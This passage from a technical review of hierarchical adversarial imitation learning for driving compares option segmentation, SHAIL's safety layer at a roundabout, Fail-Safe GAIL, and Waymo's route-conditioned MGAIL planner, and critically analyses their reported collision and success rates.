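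| 6 | Left lane, straight | Straight | Keep lane | Left side |

Segmentation A follows the manoeuvre as a driving instructor would describe it. Segmentation B just divides the road in half.

We can compare how well the two segmentations fit by multiplying π_H(o | s, o′) by π_L(a | s, o) over the six seconds. Suppose the driver takes such a gap half the time in their other recordings. In A, the high level picks "change lane" at second 2 with probability 0.5, and the steering then follows with probability 1. In B, the high level stays with "right side" with probability 1, and the low level steers left with probability 0.5. Every other factor can be 1, so both segmentations give the recording a probability of 0.5.

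More recordings of the same kind would not distinguish segmentation A from B, because the two policies produce the same driving. Option-GAIL's discriminator can't distinguish them either, because the labelling step produces the labels of whichever segmentation the current policy follows, and the learner matches them perfectly. The segmentations differ on whether the driver made a decision at second 2 or merely steered unpredictably.

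The recordings alone cannot settle the question, so some other criterion is needed. Sharma and colleagues faced this problem when they recorded an agent drawing a circle clockwise and then retracing it anticlockwise. Their autoencoder divided the drawing into semicircles, which they call "a valid solution", though not the intuitive one. When they added a penalty for switching codes, it divided the drawing into two full circles, as expected. But in the lane change, the same penalty would favour B, because B switches only once and A switches twice.

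The two information terms rank A and B in opposite order. In Directed-Info GAIL, B scores 0 and A scores log 0.5, or −0.69, because nothing before the driver's action reveals the choice made at second 2. In H-AIRL, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0, because an unpredictable choice raises the score if the steering then reveals it. Both calculations assume that the state contains no earlier sign of the decision, such as an indicator light.

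Older inverse methods divide demonstrations by other criteria. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) describes BN-IRL, which divides a demonstration so that a simple goal explains each part. The goal "be in the left lane" would explain seconds 2 to 6, giving a third segmentation. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes another method, which divides a demonstration where the local linear pattern of the movement changes, and might well cut where the steering reverses.

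### Intentions or convenient clusters

Learned options are most likely to match human intentions when each intention produces visibly different movements and appears often in the recordings. Overtaking on the left or right meets both conditions. When a driver wants to change lanes but checks the mirror and stays put because the gap is closing, the car's position alone suggests ordinary lane-keeping, and such cases are uncommon in the recordings. Yet the decision to stay is better evidence of how much the driver cares about safety than most completed lane changes are.

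Finding the same options repeatedly does not show that they are intentions. When Jing and colleagues allowed between three and six options on Hopper, the learner always ended up using three. But the demonstrator was a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, without options. The three options the learner found presumably reflect the mechanics of hopping. Options learned from driving data could similarly reflect bends, gears or traffic density.

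A segmentation's usefulness doesn't show that it matches the driver's decisions either. When Sharma and colleagues swapped the order of their two circle-drawing codes, the agent drew the circles in reverse order, which it had never seen, so the codes were good controls for producing new behaviour. Segmentation B would also provide usable controls, one for each side of the road, without corresponding to anything the driver had decided.

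Better evidence would come from something other than the recorded movements. Drivers could say what they were trying to do, or researchers could check whether a code changes when the driver looks over their shoulder, before the car moves. *IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) can use labels of this kind on some of the recordings. It learns how intentions change over time and how each one affects actions. It still assumes that someone supplies the list of possible intentions, and Seo and Unhelkar note that mental states are hard to measure.

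Even a label that correctly identifies a lane change doesn't show how much risk the driver would have accepted to make it.

### Where the work has gone since

Seo and Unhelkar's *IDIL* keeps Jing and colleagues' idea of matching options along with actions but replaces adversarial training with IQ-Learn, which is more stable. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2025) extends the approach to teams whose members, like drivers, each see only part of the situation. The set of sub-tasks is again known in advance, and labels for some recordings are optional.

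Adversarial training with codes has continued in character animation and robotics. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) describes ASE, a method that uses a GAIL-style objective to learn a range of skills from large collections of human movement. ASE suffered from mode collapse, which a successor, CALM, reduced by conditioning the discriminator on the movement the policy was supposed to imitate.

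Other recent systems do not discover options. In *SPLASH!* (2025), designers first write the low-level behaviours, and people then demonstrate the task by choosing among them, so every demonstration is already labelled with its options. *OneDemo* (2026) assumes a fixed sequence of meaningful options for a robot arm and learns only how long each should last and how to adjust it. Both approaches make the options clearer, but they give up the unlabelled recordings that make imitation attractive for driving.

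Discovering options remains difficult in general. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, notes that a full solution must simultaneously specify where each option starts, how it acts and when it ends. In traffic research, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists rewards that separate strategic intent from tactical control as a possible future direction.

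## A roundabout: choosing among fixed manoeuvres with a safety check

Options that a learner discovers for itself may not match any decision a driver makes. *SHAIL* (safety-aware hierarchical adversarial imitation learning; Jamgochian, Buehrle and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by learning only which option to pick from a fixed, hand-written menu of simple controllers, such as "reach 8 m/s in two seconds". A hand-written check removes the options that it predicts will end in a collision. On a busy American roundabout, SHAIL crashed less often than flat GAIL, but its accelerations were much less like those of the human drivers.

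### Imitation through a fixed menu

SHAIL can be trained without inferring which option a recorded driver was using, because its discriminator still receives only states and actions. The learner has to pick options that produce movements like the driver's.

To train the high level, the algorithm must connect each choice with the states and actions that follow it. Suppose the car is in state s and takes action a at step t. Some option o is running, and it began at an earlier step τ in some state h. The discount γᵗ splits into γ^τ for the time before the option began and γ^(t−τ) for the time since. Grouping all visits by h and o gives

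ρ(s, a) = Σ ρ_H(h, o) · ρ_L(s, a | h, o)

where the sum runs over all starting states and options. The high-level factor ρ_H(h, o) is the discounted frequency with which the car starts option o in state h. The low-level factor ρ_L(s, a | h, o) counts the discounted visits to s and a while that option runs, with the clock reset to zero at its start. Given h and o, the controller and the traffic determine ρ_L, so training can change only ρ_H.

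Rewards group in the same way. The reward for choosing option o in state h is the discounted sum of the discriminator rewards collected while it runs:

r̃(h, o) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

For example, suppose γ = 0.99 and an option lasts 20 steps, with a reward of 0.69 per step, which is what a perfect imitator receives under GAIL. The discounted total is about 12.6. If the option's controller brakes too abruptly at first and receives only 0.1 on each of the first five steps, the total falls to about 9.7. The high level then becomes less likely to pick that option in that situation, but it cannot make the braking gentler.

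A fixed set of manoeuvres therefore limits how closely the learner can imitate the driver. If every controller holds a constant acceleration, no sequence of choices exactly reproduces a driver who eases off the pedal gradually. The discriminator can always detect some difference, so the learner can at best choose the manoeuvres that are hardest to distinguish from the driver's.

### The safety layer

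Let ψ(o | s) be the learned preference for option o, and p_safe(o | s) the predicted probability that the option is safe. The safety layer multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π_H(o | s) = p_safe(o | s) ψ(o | s) / Σ_b p_safe(b | s) ψ(b | s)

Suppose the learned preferences are 0.7 for accelerating, 0.2 for holding speed and 0.1 for braking. If the check rates accelerating as unsafe and the other two as safe, the probabilities become 0, 0.67 and 0.33, so holding speed is still twice as likely as braking. If the check instead gives accelerating a 50% chance of being safe, the probabilities are 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15.

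*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) applies the same formula to single actions and proves that it never makes a policy less safe. The proof defines safety using the same estimates as the formula, so it offers no protection if those estimates are wrong. In the 50% example, the probability of a safe choice rises from 0.65 to 0.73. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts the formula, which reduces the probability of unsafe actions proportionally, with earlier "shields", which block them completely.

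The formula fails if no option has any chance of being safe, so SHAIL always permits the hardest braking, even if the check predicts a collision. It also lets an option end early, with probability 1 − p_safe(o | s) at each step, so a car that has begun to accelerate can switch options when another car gets in its way.

The layer also limits what the learner can learn about danger. When the check blocks accelerating, the preference for accelerating cancels out of the formula. If that preference rises from 0.7 to 0.97 and holding speed stays twice as likely as braking, the final probabilities are still 0 for accelerating, 0.67 for holding speed and 0.33 for braking. Training in that state therefore does not correct a learned preference for accelerating. If the check blocks everything except hard braking, the car brakes hard whether the learned preference for it is 0.9 or 0.001. In the situations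 the check rates as most dangerous, ψ is a poor guide to what the human drivers were trying to avoid.

### One roundabout, more than 750 vehicles

The recordings come from a data set described in *INTERACTION Dataset* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2019). Zhan and colleagues filmed traffic from drones and extracted vehicle positions ten times a second. The roundabout has seven branches, six with stop signs and one with a yield sign. It is so busy that a driver may wait minutes to enter, and some lose patience, so the demonstrations include impatient as well as cautious driving. In one sequence, a car enters without the right of way and forces a circulating car to stop. Zhan and colleagues note that drivers with the right of way mostly expect such violations and are ready to react.

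Jamgochian and colleagues used five recordings from this roundabout, containing more than 750 vehicle tracks. In their simulator, the learned driver replaces one recorded car, follows that car's path and controls only its own acceleration. It receives its own speed and turn rate, plus the relative position and velocity of the nearest vehicle in each of five sectors around it. The other cars replay their recorded movements. In testing, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) takes over a replayed car that is about to cause a collision through no fault of the learned driver.

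Each option has a target speed and a time for reaching it, and its controller holds the constant acceleration needed to reach that speed in that time. The safety check rejects an option if the car would hit another vehicle, assuming that all other vehicles keep their current velocity.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained and tested on the same recording. In the second, they trained on four recordings and tested on the fifth. They trained each learned model five times, and the table gives averages with a spread of two standard deviations. The divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the driver's accelerations and the humans'.

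| Driver | Collision-free runs, same recording (%) | Collision-free runs, held-out recording (%) | Divergence, same recording | Divergence, held-out recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 66.2 | 56.3 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| Cloning | 45.3 ± 3.0 | 40.4 ± 3.1 | 0.275 ± 0.017 | 0.290 ± 0.018 |
| Flat GAIL | 68.3 ± 4.8 | 51.6 ± 6.8 | 0.016 ± 0.021 | 0.031 ± 0.018 |
| SHAIL without safety layer | 53.0 ± 24.1 | 39.9 ± 8.6 | 0.333 ± 0.008 | 0.328 ± 0.016 |
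| SHAIL | 77.7 ± 3.1 | 64.4 ± 6.8 | 0.312 ± 0.012 | 0.300 ± 0.027 |

SHAIL beat flat GAIL by 9.4 percentage points on the familiar recording and by 12.8 on the held-out one. The first lead is clear, but the ranges for the second overlap slightly. Jamgochian and colleagues note that the lead was larger on unseen vehicles, but the extra 3.4 points are small compared with the spreads. Those spreads reflect only differences between training runs. With a single held-out recording, we can't tell how much the results would vary from one hour of traffic to another.

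Even with its safety check, SHAIL crashed in 22% of runs on the familiar recording and 36% on the held-out one. Jamgochian and colleagues write that the layer makes it possible to "guarantee that only safe and feasible actions are executed". That guarantee would require an accurate check and at least one safe option. A car waiting at a stop sign has a velocity of zero, so the check assumes it will stay stopped, and six of the seven branches have stop signs. If "velocity" includes direction, the check also assumes that circulating cars will go straight. For a car going round a 20-metre-radius circle at 8 m/s, that prediction is about six metres out after two seconds.

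### Where the improvement came from

On the familiar recording, 53.0% of runs with the hierarchy alone were free of collisions, compared with 68.3% for flat GAIL. The whole improvement therefore depends on the safety layer, whose knowledge came from programmers rather than from the demonstrations.

The comparison doesn't show which part of the layer mattered. Removing it also removed early termination, so a car that had chosen "reach 8 m/s in two seconds" had to finish accelerating whatever happened in front of it. Jamgochian and colleagues give this as one reason for the poor results. According to the experiment's published code, sisl's *InteractionImitation*, the version without the layer also reused the settings that worked best with the layer. Those settings include the menu of options, which may have been a bad choice without a safety check.

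Flat GAIL was also at a disadvantage because the learner's inputs did not include the car's planned path, which the check uses to predict collisions. A fairer comparison would let the same check veto flat GAIL's individual accelerations. Another useful baseline would choose at random among the options that pass the check. If this baseline crashed as rarely as SHAIL, imitation would have contributed nothing to safety.

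### Why the safer driver looked less human

On acceleration, SHAIL's divergence from the human drivers was 0.312 and flat GAIL's was 0.016. Jamgochian and colleagues attribute SHAIL's higher divergence to its crude controllers, which hold one acceleration and then switch to another, so the car moves jerkily. Their ablation supports this explanation by ruling out the safety layer as the cause, since the same controllers had a divergence of 0.333 without it. But crude controllers are not the only way to get a high divergence, because cloning, which could choose any acceleration at any moment, still reached 0.275.

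SHAIL was closer to the human drivers on other measures. After ten seconds on the familiar recording, its position error was 14.7 metres, about the same as flat GAIL's 14.9. On the held-out recording it did worse, with 18.1 metres against 14.7. Its average speeds were roughly human, about as close to the drivers' as flat GAIL's were, but it accelerated and braked differently.

Better controllers should help if crude ones are the problem. In *Combining Model-Based Controllers and Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Traffic Simulation*, Chen, Ji and colleagues use a learned high-level policy to continually adjust the settings of the IDM and a standard steering controller, such as the preferred speed, the time gap to the car ahead and the target lane. Training combines the adversarial reward with penalties for bad driving. On recordings from German motorways, the system reproduced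 the drivers' mix of speeds better than reward-augmented GAIL did and had a lower collision rate (2.3% against 4.9%), and its cars never left the road.

This supports the controller explanation, although motorway driving is easier than a seven-way roundabout. The IDM with default settings had the lowest collision rate, 1.3%. Safety again came mainly from the hand-written controllers, and adjusting them to behave more like people reduced that safety somewhat. Chen, Ji and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between human-like driving and safety.

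A policy can be made safer without imitating human drivers less closely. *Exploring the trade off between human driving imitation and safety* reports tests on a German roundabout from the same data set, where policies again controlled only motion along a set path. Flat GAIL collided in 40% of runs. A method that combined GAIL's reward with a hand-written one, and trained in both replayed and reacting traffic, collided in 10%. It was also closer than GAIL to the human drivers after five seconds and about as close after fifteen. When the replayed cars in the test were replaced with IDM cars that react, the collision rates rose to 78% for GAIL and 32% for the combined method. Collision rates measured in replayed traffic, including SHAIL's, may therefore be a poor guide to how a policy copes when other drivers respond to it.

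### Guarantees against the worst case

*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) uses a much stricter definition of safety. An action is safe only if the car can follow it with a plan that avoids a collision whatever the other drivers do, within limits on their speed and acceleration.

Suppose a car needs three seconds to enter a roundabout and clear the path of a circulating car, which is 30 metres away and moving at 8 m/s. At constant speed, the circulating car arrives after 3.75 seconds, so SHAIL's check would allow the entry. If the circulating car could accelerate at 4 m/s², it might arrive in under 2.4 seconds, and the worst-case test would reject the entry unless the entering car could still avoid a collision.

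Accelerations are continuous, so no algorithm can test them all. Fail-Safe GAIL divides the possible actions into boxes and calculates the worst-case clearance for the action at the centre of each. If that clearance is 2 metres, and a change of 1 m/s² can reduce it by at most 4 metres, then every action within 0.5 m/s² of the centre is safe. The general limit on this rate may grow exponentially with the planning horizon, and the method could then certify only tiny regions. A second version tests the corners of each box instead, which is enough if the dynamics are linear and the safety cost is convex.

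The policy then proposes an action. If the action lies in a safe box, the car carries it out. Otherwise the safety layer moves the action into the nearest safe box. There is an exact formula for the resulting probabilities, so adversarial training can take the safety layer into account.

The guarantee also depends on a stored fallback plan, such as an emergency stop or a swerve. Whenever the car takes an action from a safe box, it stores a plan that would keep it safe afterwards, and it follows that plan if it finds no safe box at the next step. A car that starts with at least one safe action therefore stays safe for the whole run. SHAIL also falls back on hard braking, but it doesn't check that braking will keep the car safe.

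Geiger and Straehle also compare training with the safety layer and adding it only afterwards. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), in *Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in Generic Urban Scenarios*, add a safety controller only at test time. Such a controller can force the car into a safe but unfamiliar place. In Geiger and Straehle's example, it pushes the car onto the side strip of a motorway, and the policy never gets back into its lane because it never practised this. Geiger and Straehle prove that, over T steps, the gap in total cost between learner and demonstrator grows at most in proportion to T if the layer is present in training, but can grow with T² if it is added later. SHAIL trains with its layer in place, but the theorem assumes that the demonstrator is always safe and that the layer never alters anything the demonstrator would do.

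In tests on about 1,500 recorded trajectories from a straight stretch of German motorway, Fail-Safe GAIL never crashed or left the road. Ordinary GAIL did so in 13% of runs with a simple policy and 11% with a more flexible one. Fail-Safe GAIL imitated the drivers somewhat less accurately. With the simple policy, its average position error over four seconds was about 0.59 metres, compared with 0.47 for ordinary GAIL. Adding the safety layer only at test time also prevented every crash and gave an error of 0.60 metres, so the large theoretical penalty hardly appeared in these tests.

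The zero depends on the setting, because Geiger and Straehle removed starting positions that were already unsafe. They also ignored cars once they were behind the learner, since a hostile driver behind could make almost any position unsafe. They acknowledge that worst-case reasoning can make a car too cautious. At the American roundabout, a car that waited for a provably safe gap might hardly ever enter. Human drivers enter partly because they expect the other driver to slow down if necessary. How much a driver relies on that expectation is part of the driver's implicit objective, and the worst-case rule overrides that part.

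### Learning which options are safe

A system could also learn from experience how an option usually turns out. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, use SHAIL's formula with a learned estimate in place of its constant-velocity prediction. They define the safety of an option as the expected product of the safety probabilities of its individual steps:

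P(safe | s, o) = E[ Πₜ P(safe | sₜ, aₜ) ]

An option with 20 steps, each 99% safe, is only 82% safe overall. A second network, the *safety critic*, learns to predict this overall probability without a model of the traffic, by comparing its estimate at each step with what happens next. On the roundabout, it could learn that cars waiting at stop signs often pull out.

The test used a simulated town on a grid, where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. A learner whose critic was trained beforehand committed almost no safety violations on the larger map. One that trained its critic while learning to drive committed 87% fewer violations than a learner that chose among the same options without a shield. Neither learned by imitation, since the only reward was for reaching the destination. The critic learned which routes led towards the pedestrians, but the safety probabilities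 for single steps came from logical rules written by the programmers, including the rule that driving into pedestrians is unsafe. Ascari and colleagues assumed these rules were correct.

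## San Francisco: a route planner above an adversarially trained driver

SHAIL's high level picks a new target speed every few seconds. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues, 2022), from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, describes a system whose high level picks a whole route through San Francisco, while one learned policy does all the driving along it. In tests on tens of thousands of short simulated drives, the system succeeded almost as often as the drivers it imitated but collided roughly 15 times as often.

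### Choosing the route

The high level searches a detailed map and learns nothing from demonstrations. Each node in the map is a point in a lane, and each edge is a manoeuvre, such as staying in the lane, turning, merging or changing lanes. An edge's weight is mainly the time that manoeuvre has taken in the past. An A* search finds the route with the lowest total weight, using estimates of the remaining weight to avoid examining every path. Engineers explicitly set the objective at this level, which is for the car to arrive quickly.

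The low level receives the route as a sequence of points, along with the car's recent movements, other road users, the lanes and the traffic lights. A policy that takes its goal as an input is called *goal-conditioned* and written π(a | s, g).

While the fleet was collecting data, each demonstrator tried to follow a route from the route planner. Bronstein and colleagues could therefore train the policy on each demonstrator's real goal. InfoGAIL has to infer its codes, and Option-GAIL its options, from the demonstrators' movements.

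### Sending the gradient back through the simulator

Ordinary GAIL treats the simulator as a black box and learns by trial and error. Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016), in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that this gives noisy estimates and needs many runs, although the discriminator is a neural network whose output has an exact derivative. Their method, *model-based GAIL* (MGAIL), uses that derivative. If the next state is s′ = f(s, a) and θ stands for the policy's weights, the chain rule gives

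dD/dθ = ∂D/∂a · da/dθ + ∂D/∂s · ds/dθ

ds′/dθ = ∂f/∂s · ds/dθ + ∂f/∂a · da/dθ

The second line carries the effect of an early action forward into every later state, so training can use a poor position at step 30 to correct the steering at step 1. The calculation still works when actions are random, because the policy computes an average action and a spread, then adds to the average the spread multiplied by a random number that doesn't depend on θ.

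Baram and colleagues had to learn f from data. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes the trade-off: GAIL uses an approximate gradient in the real environment, while MGAIL uses the exact gradient in an approximate environment, and errors in the learned f can bias training badly. Waymo's simulator needs no learned f, because an action is simply the change in the car's state:

s′ = s + a

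Suppose a car starts in the middle of its lane and moves 0.1 metres to the right on each of three steps, so that its distance from the centre, y, is 0.1, 0.2 and then 0.3 metres. If log D = −y² and the other movements stay fixed, the derivative of the summed log D is −2 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) = −1.2 for the first movement, −1.0 for the second and −0.6 for the third. The update shifts all three movements to the left, and it shifts the first one most because that movement affected all three positions. These derivatives can be calculated from a single simulated run.

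The simple dynamics don't model tyres or brakes, so a simulated car can stop faster than a real one could. The policy can learn about stopping distances only from how the demonstrators moved. Bronstein and colleagues use a separate controller to turn the chosen movements into real ones.

The low level minimises a mixture of the adversarial loss and ordinary cloning. In the main experiments the adversarial part has twice the weight:

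L = −2 E_π[ log D(s) ] − E_E[ log π(a | s, g) ]

The discriminator receives only states, so it scores the car's position and movement through traffic, while the cloning term supplies the demonstrator's action. A reward of log D can encourage a learner to end its runs early, but not when every run lasts the same ten seconds.

### Whose driving the data contain

The data set has 10 million ten-second segments from Waymo's fleet in San Francisco, covering over 100,000 miles. The segments add up to about 27,800 hours, so at 100,000 miles the average speed would be under 4 miles an hour. Unless the segments overlap or the true mileage is much higher, the cars spent much of the time stopped or crawling.

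Bronstein and colleagues call the demonstrator "the expert" without saying who or what was driving. A follow-up, *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022), explains that an expert can be a combination of human drivers and well-tested planning software. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), which adds reinforcement learning to imitation, describes its 100,000 miles of San Francisco fleet data as human driving.

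If planning software drove some of the segments, the caution in those recordings reflects rules and cost functions that engineers wrote. A method that inferred an implicit objective from that caution would be recovering Waymo's own specification.

### Driving the demonstrator's route

The first test used 82,198 segments of ordinary city driving. The policy started from the first frame of each recording and received the route the demonstrator had been given. Other road users replayed their recorded movements. A segment counted as a success if, for ten seconds, the car stayed on the road and on the route and hit nothing. "Both" means MGAIL plus cloning, and all figures are percentages of segments.

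| Driver | Success | Left the route | Collision | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed demonstrator | 98.62 | 1.07 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Cloning, with route | 94.18 | 0.69 | 4.60 | 0.75 |
| MGAIL, with route | 97.45 | 0.74 | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| Both, with route | 98.22 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Both, without route | 89.84 | 8.93 | 1.25 | 0.73 |

Adversarial training in the simulator produced most of the reduction in collisions, cutting the rate from 4.60% to 1.20%. Adding the cloning loss brought it down to 0.77%. All the models that received the route left it less often than the demonstrators did.

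This last result explains how the best model came within 0.4 points of the demonstrators' success rate, in which a missed turn and a collision count equally as failures. Leaving the route accounted for 78% of the demonstrators' failures, while 43% of the best model's failures involved a collision. The model offset most of its extra collisions by missing fewer turns.

A collision in 0.77% of ten-second segments is about one every 22 minutes of driving. The demonstrators' 0.05% may not be real collisions. *Waymax* (2023), which introduces Waymo's public simulator, attributes the small collision rates of replayed recordings to noise in the estimated positions and outlines of vehicles. Some of the model's collisions are also artificial, because a replayed car cannot brake for it. But this affects every model in the table, and the demonstrators' recorded driving shows that these segments could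 be driven safely.

The best model also travelled 5% further along the route than the demonstrators on average. It may have driven slightly faster, or a few segments in which the demonstrator barely moved may have raised the average, because an average of ratios gives those segments a lot of weight.

### Asking for a different turn

A policy that successfully drives the demonstrator's route may not be using the route input. The recorded traffic contains hints about where the demonstrator went, such as a gap that stays open because the demonstrator's car was in it. Bronstein and colleagues therefore selected 18,593 segments in which the planner had found more than one route and gave the policy a route that the demonstrator had not followed, such as a right turn at a junction where the demonstrator went straight.

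| Driver | Success, recorded route (%) | Success, new route (%) | Collision, recorded route (%) | Collision, new route (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, with route | 92.22 | 80.34 | 4.94 | 11.09 |
| MGAIL, with route | 95.91 | 88.11 | 1.31 | 4.78 |
| Both, with route | 97.05 | 89.65 | 0.67 | 4.41 |
| Both, without route | 71.97 | 20.27 | 1.72 | 1.69 |

The best model's success rate fell from 97.05% to 89.65%, a much smaller drop than cloning's. Without the route, success fell from 71.97% on recorded routes to 20.27%, because the model mostly went where the demonstrator had gone. Bronstein and colleagues attribute this to cues that correlate with the original route, such as the movements of other vehicles. A policy can't be expected to make a required turn without being given the route, but the 71.97% shows how well the surroundings alone predict the demonstrator's choice. For example,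 a car in a left-turn lane will usually turn left. The demonstrator's route was also the planner's fastest.

But the route input also increased collisions on new routes, from 1.69% of segments to 4.41%. Without the input, the model carried on with the traffic instead of trying to make the new turn through cars whose recorded drivers had never had to allow for it. A driver who can't get across safely would normally miss the turn and find another way, but the route for Waymo's simulated car stayed the same for the whole segment, and the test counted leaving it as a failure.

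No demonstrator drove the new routes in these scenes, so it is unclear what success rate a careful driver could have reached. Some of the turns may have been impossible from the car's starting position.

### Traffic that responds

To make the test on new routes fairer, Bronstein and colleagues replaced the eight road users nearest the car's recorded path with learned ones that react. These came from *Symphony* (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a paper on realistic traffic for simulators, and were also trained with a mixture of MGAIL and cloning. The test used 4,406 segments in which at least eight road users were in full view, so it contained more congestion than the other tests.

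In these segments, the best model collided in 14.09% of cases when the other traffic was replayed and 7.27% when it reacted. The collision rate for behavioral cloning with the route fell from 32.29% to 17.22%. The best model also left its route slightly less often when traffic reacted, which suggests that some turns were possible only if another driver made room.

Reacting traffic can lower the collision rate by removing collisions that happened only because replayed cars could not brake, but also by letting other drivers compensate for the policy's mistakes. The second effect can be large. In *Waymax*, a planner trained by reinforcement learning among reacting cars collided in 6.5% of segments when tested with such cars, but in 25.2% when the traffic was replayed. *Waymax* attributes this to the reacting cars always stopping for the planner, so that it had little need to learn to avoid them.

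Waymo's policy had not trained among cars that reacted to it, so it could not have learned to rely on them, but in testing they could still have prevented some of its collisions. They may also have caused some of the remaining ones, and Bronstein and colleagues found it hard to assign fault. Counting how often the other cars had to brake hard for the policy would help to separate flaws in the simulation from bad driving.

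On the German roundabout described earlier, collision rates rose when the other cars reacted to the learner instead of replaying their recorded paths. A likely reason is that the learner followed the recorded car's path, and the drivers in the recording had already made room for that car. When the learner takes a new route, the drivers in the recording have not made room for it.

### Hard segments and rare events

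Most driving is easy, so an average over ordinary traffic can hide how a planner performs in dangerous moments. Bronstein and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which recordings would lead to a realistic collision or close call if a planner drove them in simulation. Human labellers had identified 5,600 such cases among 145,000 simulated runs. The researchers then used the classifier's scores to pick easy, medium and hard subsets of the test data.

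Every driver, including the replayed demonstrator, succeeded less often on the harder subsets, and new routes were harder than recorded ones at every difficulty level. MGAIL's advantage over cloning was largest on the hard segments. MGAIL alone did at least as well as the mixture with cloning on easy segments, but the mixture did better on harder ones. Bronstein and colleagues plot these success rates without giving numbers. The hard subset for new routes has only 302 segments, so a success rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

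The hard subset for recorded routes has 2,401 segments, or 2.9% of the full test set. A model that crashed in every one of them and drove perfectly everywhere else would still have an overall success rate of 97.1%, only 1.5 points below the demonstrators'. The overall rate is therefore a poor measure of how a model drives in the segments where safety matters most.

The training data have the same imbalance. In their follow-up, Bronstein and colleagues looked through a random sample and found that in about half of the segments the fleet's car was the only road user moving. In another quarter, others were moving but not necessarily close enough to affect it. Using the same planning agent and over 14,000 hours of driving, they compared several ways of choosing the training data:

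| Training data | Collisions (%) | Left the route (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1.46 | 1.38 |
| Random 10% | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15 | 1.14 |
| Hardest 10% | 1.23 | 1.33 |
| 10%, shifting gradually towards hard segments | 1.25 | 1.19 |

Training on a random tenth of the data worked as well as training on all of it, so another 12,000 hours of ordinary driving added almost nothing. Training only on the hardest tenth reduced collisions, but the resulting model did worse on easy segments than the one trained on the random tenth, particularly at staying on the route and on the road. The gradual shift gave the best overall result.

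The information about which segments were hard came from simulated failures and from people who judged which of those failures were realistic, not from the recordings. The improvement is therefore partly due to human judgement about danger, even though the policy's loss function contained no penalty for collisions.

Selecting hard segments also works only if the data contain some. An event that happens once in a million miles would probably not appear in 100,000 miles of recordings. Waymo has since driven much farther than that, as the title of its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) indicates. But Bronstein and colleagues tested their policy only in simulation, so Waymo's record on the road isn't evidence about it.

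### What a known goal settles

Giving the policy its route removes a large ambiguity. If a driver moves into the right-hand lane, the recording alone doesn't show whether the driver wanted to turn right or pass a slow lorry. With the route as an input, the policy can learn to link the first kind of lane change to an upcoming turn, and users can later request a turn that no one demonstrated in that scene. *Waymax* reports a smaller benefit on public data, where adding the route to a cloned policy cut the share of segments in which it went off-route from 2.31% to 0.96%.

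Waymo could do this because its own planner had assigned the routes. For an ordinary commuter, someone has to infer the goal from the rest of the recording. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Igl, Shah and colleagues, 2023), also from Waymo, uses a traffic light that is red half the time to explain how this can go badly wrong. During training, an encoder summarises the driver's whole future as a goal, and the policy learns to reproduce the driving from that goal. The easiest summary is "stop" or "go". The policy can then reproduce every recording perfectly while ignoring the light.

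A new simulation has no record of what happens next, so the system draws a goal at random, and the car drives through half of the red lights. Even the driver's final position can reveal how long the driver waited, because a car that waits longer doesn't get as far.

On Waymo's public motion data, a hierarchical policy of this kind collided in 35.08% of segments, compared with 5.39% for flat MGAIL and 1.16% for the recordings. Igl and colleagues reduced this to about 4.2% by also training the policy on randomly drawn goals, for which the discriminator provided the only training signal. A policy that obeys a random "go" at a red light drives unrealistically and earns a low reward, so it learns to respond to the light itself. Goals then remain useful only for choices the driver controls, such as which way to turn. The resulting policy also matched the recorded range of routes and distances more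 closely than flat MGAIL did.

The San Francisco system avoids this problem because its route is assigned before the drive and so doesn't reveal the timing of the lights. But the route also doesn't specify how much risk the driver would accept to follow it. In the follow-up experiment, the model trained on the easiest segments was the best at staying on its route and by far the worst at avoiding collisions. Bronstein and colleagues suspect that it had learned to follow the route at the expense of safety. Driving on empty roads doesn't show whether a driver would give up a turn to avoid a collision.

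Goals can also introduce errors. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), an open training recipe for driving policies, lists "target point bias", a policy's tendency to head for the next goal point instead of following the road, as one of two key challenges. Another recent approach, Wang's *DriveZero* (2026), trains a goal-conditioned teacher by reinforcement learning and gives it varied driving intentions, so that a camera-based planner can learn from manoeuvres that the recordings lack.

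### A different hierarchy: hGAIL

*Hierarchical Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Mid-level Input Generation for Autonomous Driving* (Couto and Antonelo, 2023) uses "hierarchical" in a different sense, for a system that separates perception from driving rather than decision-making from driving. The first module of this system, hGAIL, turns images from three front cameras into a simplified top-down view of the desired route, the drivable area and the lane boundaries. The second module, trained by GAIL with some cloning, uses that view to steer and accelerate. The first module receives the route as points about 50 metres apart and draws it on the road, but doesn't choose a manoeuvre or a destination.

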